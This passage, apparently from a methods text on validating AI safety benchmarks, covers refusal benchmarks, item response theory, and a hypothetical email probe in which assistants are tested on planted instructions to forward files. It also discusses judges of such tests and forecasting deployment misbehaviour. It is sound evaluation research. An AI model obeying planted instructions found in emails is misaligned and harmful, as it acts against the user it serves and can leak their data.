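If a concept has several parts, a probe for it may be adding up different things. Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested whether the tendency to refuse dangerous requests has several parts in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), using published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets seem to measure this tendency. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, with results for 81 models on 398 usable items.

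The analysis uses item response theory, which estimates how able each model is and how difficult each item is from the pattern of passes and failures. With one underlying property, the chance that model i passes item j is:

P(pass) = σ[aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)]

Here θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts the result into a probability. The alternative gives each model three tendencies, one each for direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If refusal is a single property, the two extra tendencies should add little.

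Stewart and colleagues fitted both versions to 80% of the results and predicted the remaining 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They measured error with log-loss, which is lower when a version assigns higher probabilities to the actual results. The best one-property version had a log-loss of 0.322 and the three-property version 0.258, which means the typical probability assigned to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-property version did better in every split.

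Copyright requests probably account for much of this. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising harm. When the researchers removed those items, separating direct requests from scenarios still helped in all five splits, but reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. In the three-property version, the tendency to refuse direct requests and the tendency to refuse requests in scenarios also had a correlation of 0.785. The results are evidence against a single property behind the whole HarmBench score, but they leave open whether these two tendencies are really different properties.

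In a second check, the researchers tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the same estimated tendency to refuse had the same chance of passing each item. The two developers' models differed on 13 items when matched on the single score, but on only one when matched separately on each of the three tendencies. This fits the idea that the single score mixed different behaviours, but the separate estimates may also have absorbed real differences between the developers. Two language models gave the verdicts, and the researchers counted only a perfect score from both as a pass, so another scoring rule might give a different structure.

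An email probe that mixed visible and hidden instructions could have the same problem, so its evaluator should report a separate delta for each kind, whether or not the two share an underlying property.

### General ability as a rival explanation

Discriminant evidence requires the evaluator to name something else the probe might be measuring. For the email probe, ability is an obvious candidate, because an assistant that can't work out how to forward a file will pass every item.

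The treatment of invalid output can greatly change a model's InjecAgent score. Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted 32% of the attacks among those. If Wang and colleagues had counted invalid output as safe, the figure would have been 74%, and if they had counted it as a successful attack, 12%. More knowledgeable models tended to produce more valid output, so this choice would affect weak models most.

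Wang and colleagues also checked whether the safety scores were related to success at ordinary customer-service tasks. After adjusting for knowledge, they found no significant relation for any of the scores. This is weak discriminant evidence, because with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62. The interval for InjecAgent ran from −0.28 to +0.62, so they could easily have missed a sizeable link.

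BBQ, the bias benchmark whose scores fell when a scaffold split up its questions, is a clearer failure. If a BBQ passage doesn't say which of two gym-goers is strong, a model that picks the man may be biased, or it may have reasoned badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), ignoring the direction of each correlation. Some of the apparent drop in safety under that scaffold may therefore have been a drop in reasoning performance.

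Benchmarks can also pass this kind of test. OR-Bench matched other benchmarks of needless refusal far better than it matched benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### What an unproven comparison can refute

The main objection to convergent evidence is that agreement with another benchmark proves little if nobody has validated that benchmark. Desai and colleagues say that few if any benchmarks have been validated this way. For example, two injection tests could agree perfectly and both be wrong if their judges fail any assistant that mentions the planted instruction.

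Disagreement between tests is more useful than agreement because it counts against a claim even when neither test is known to be valid. If two tests rank the same systems in clearly different orders, they can't both be good measures of the same property. Even without a second benchmark, the "always unsafe" result refutes the claim that a high F1 on R-Judge requires an ability to tell safe from unsafe.

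Coston turns this logic into a formal test for algorithms that predict an outcome. The evaluator names an outcome that the algorithm ought to predict and one that it ought not to be predicting instead. The starting hypothesis is that the flaw exists, meaning that the algorithm predicts the unwanted outcome at least as well as the intended one. With L as the prediction error:

H₀: E[L(unwanted)] ≤ E[L(intended)]

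An algorithm passes if the data reject this hypothesis. Passing is evidence that the algorithm doesn't have that one flaw, because an algorithm with the flaw would probably not have passed. If an algorithm doesn't pass, the result is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

For the email probe, the intended outcome could be a human ruling on whether the assistant obeyed the planted instruction, and the unwanted outcome could be whether the run contained an attack. The table applies the test to three possible judges over the 100 runs. Each judge's verdicts are first converted into predicted probabilities, separately for each outcome. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

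| Judge | Delta (points) | Error for "attack present" | Error for "instruction obeyed" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the outbox correctly | 40 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.19 |
| Fails every run that contains a planted instruction | 100 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Tosses a coin | about 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | +0.09 |

The second judge has the largest delta but does not pass. An evaluator could also refute the claim that this judge predicts obedience better than it predicts the presence of an attack. The evaluator would reverse the test, using that claim as the starting hypothesis, and these data would reject it.

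The coin-tossing judge is useless but passes the test. Half of the 100 runs contain an attack, but only 20 contain a real failure, so a low guess about failure is usually nearly right. The test rules out only one named flaw. The delta would have caught this judge, so the two checks work best together.

Coston's law-school example raises the same difficulty. A model trained to predict first-year grades predicted success better than it predicted gender, so it passed for gender but not for race. Race was the best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students. The concern is justified because the model's AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was also higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63). The low prediction error for race would not be enough evidence by itself, since 93% of the students were white and a model with no information about them could also predict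 race with a small error.

The objection about unproven standards still applies here, but less strongly. Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, with re-arrest as the intended outcome, and stresses that re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. Even if COMPAS had passed, the test would not have shown that the score measures the risk of offending. Likewise, the test of the email probe assumes that human rulings are closer to the intended property than the presence of an attack is. This assumption is much easier to defend than the full validity of another benchmark.

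### Forecasting failures in use

Safety evaluators often assume that test scores are linked to harm when models are used. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes chains of proxies for real harm whose validity is "assumed rather than justified". In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build safety benchmarks, one interviewee complained that nothing clear follows from a good or bad score.

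Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model, then measured the real rate after release with the same automated graders.

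They compared this simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Developers who select probes for their large deltas are also collecting inputs that make models fail, so their probes may be similarly poor at predicting changes in real rates. However, the study didn't test planted instructions or compare attacked runs with clean ones. Such prompts can still be useful for finding rare and severe failures.

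Across 60 forecasts, the simulation's predicted rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which would raise the correlation even for a crude forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, when the actual figure was 35.2. The predicted and actual rates both relied on the same graders, so accurate forecasts don't show that the graders were right.

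A forecast also has to match the set-up in which people will use the system. Gringras proposes publishing, beside each safety score, the number of cases per extra failure caused by the expected set-up. That number was 14 for the scaffold that split up questions.

Testing the email probe's forecasts would be slow, because attacks on any one mailbox are rare. If one email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, 100,000 emails contain about 10. An assistant that obeys 40% of them would cause four incidents and one that obeys 20% would cause two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To distinguish the two reliably, the evaluator would need about 80 planted instructions per assistant, or about 800,000 emails each. Authorised testers could get results much sooner by planting 80 harmless instructions in live mailboxes, but the results would then depend on how closely those instructions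 resembled real attacks.
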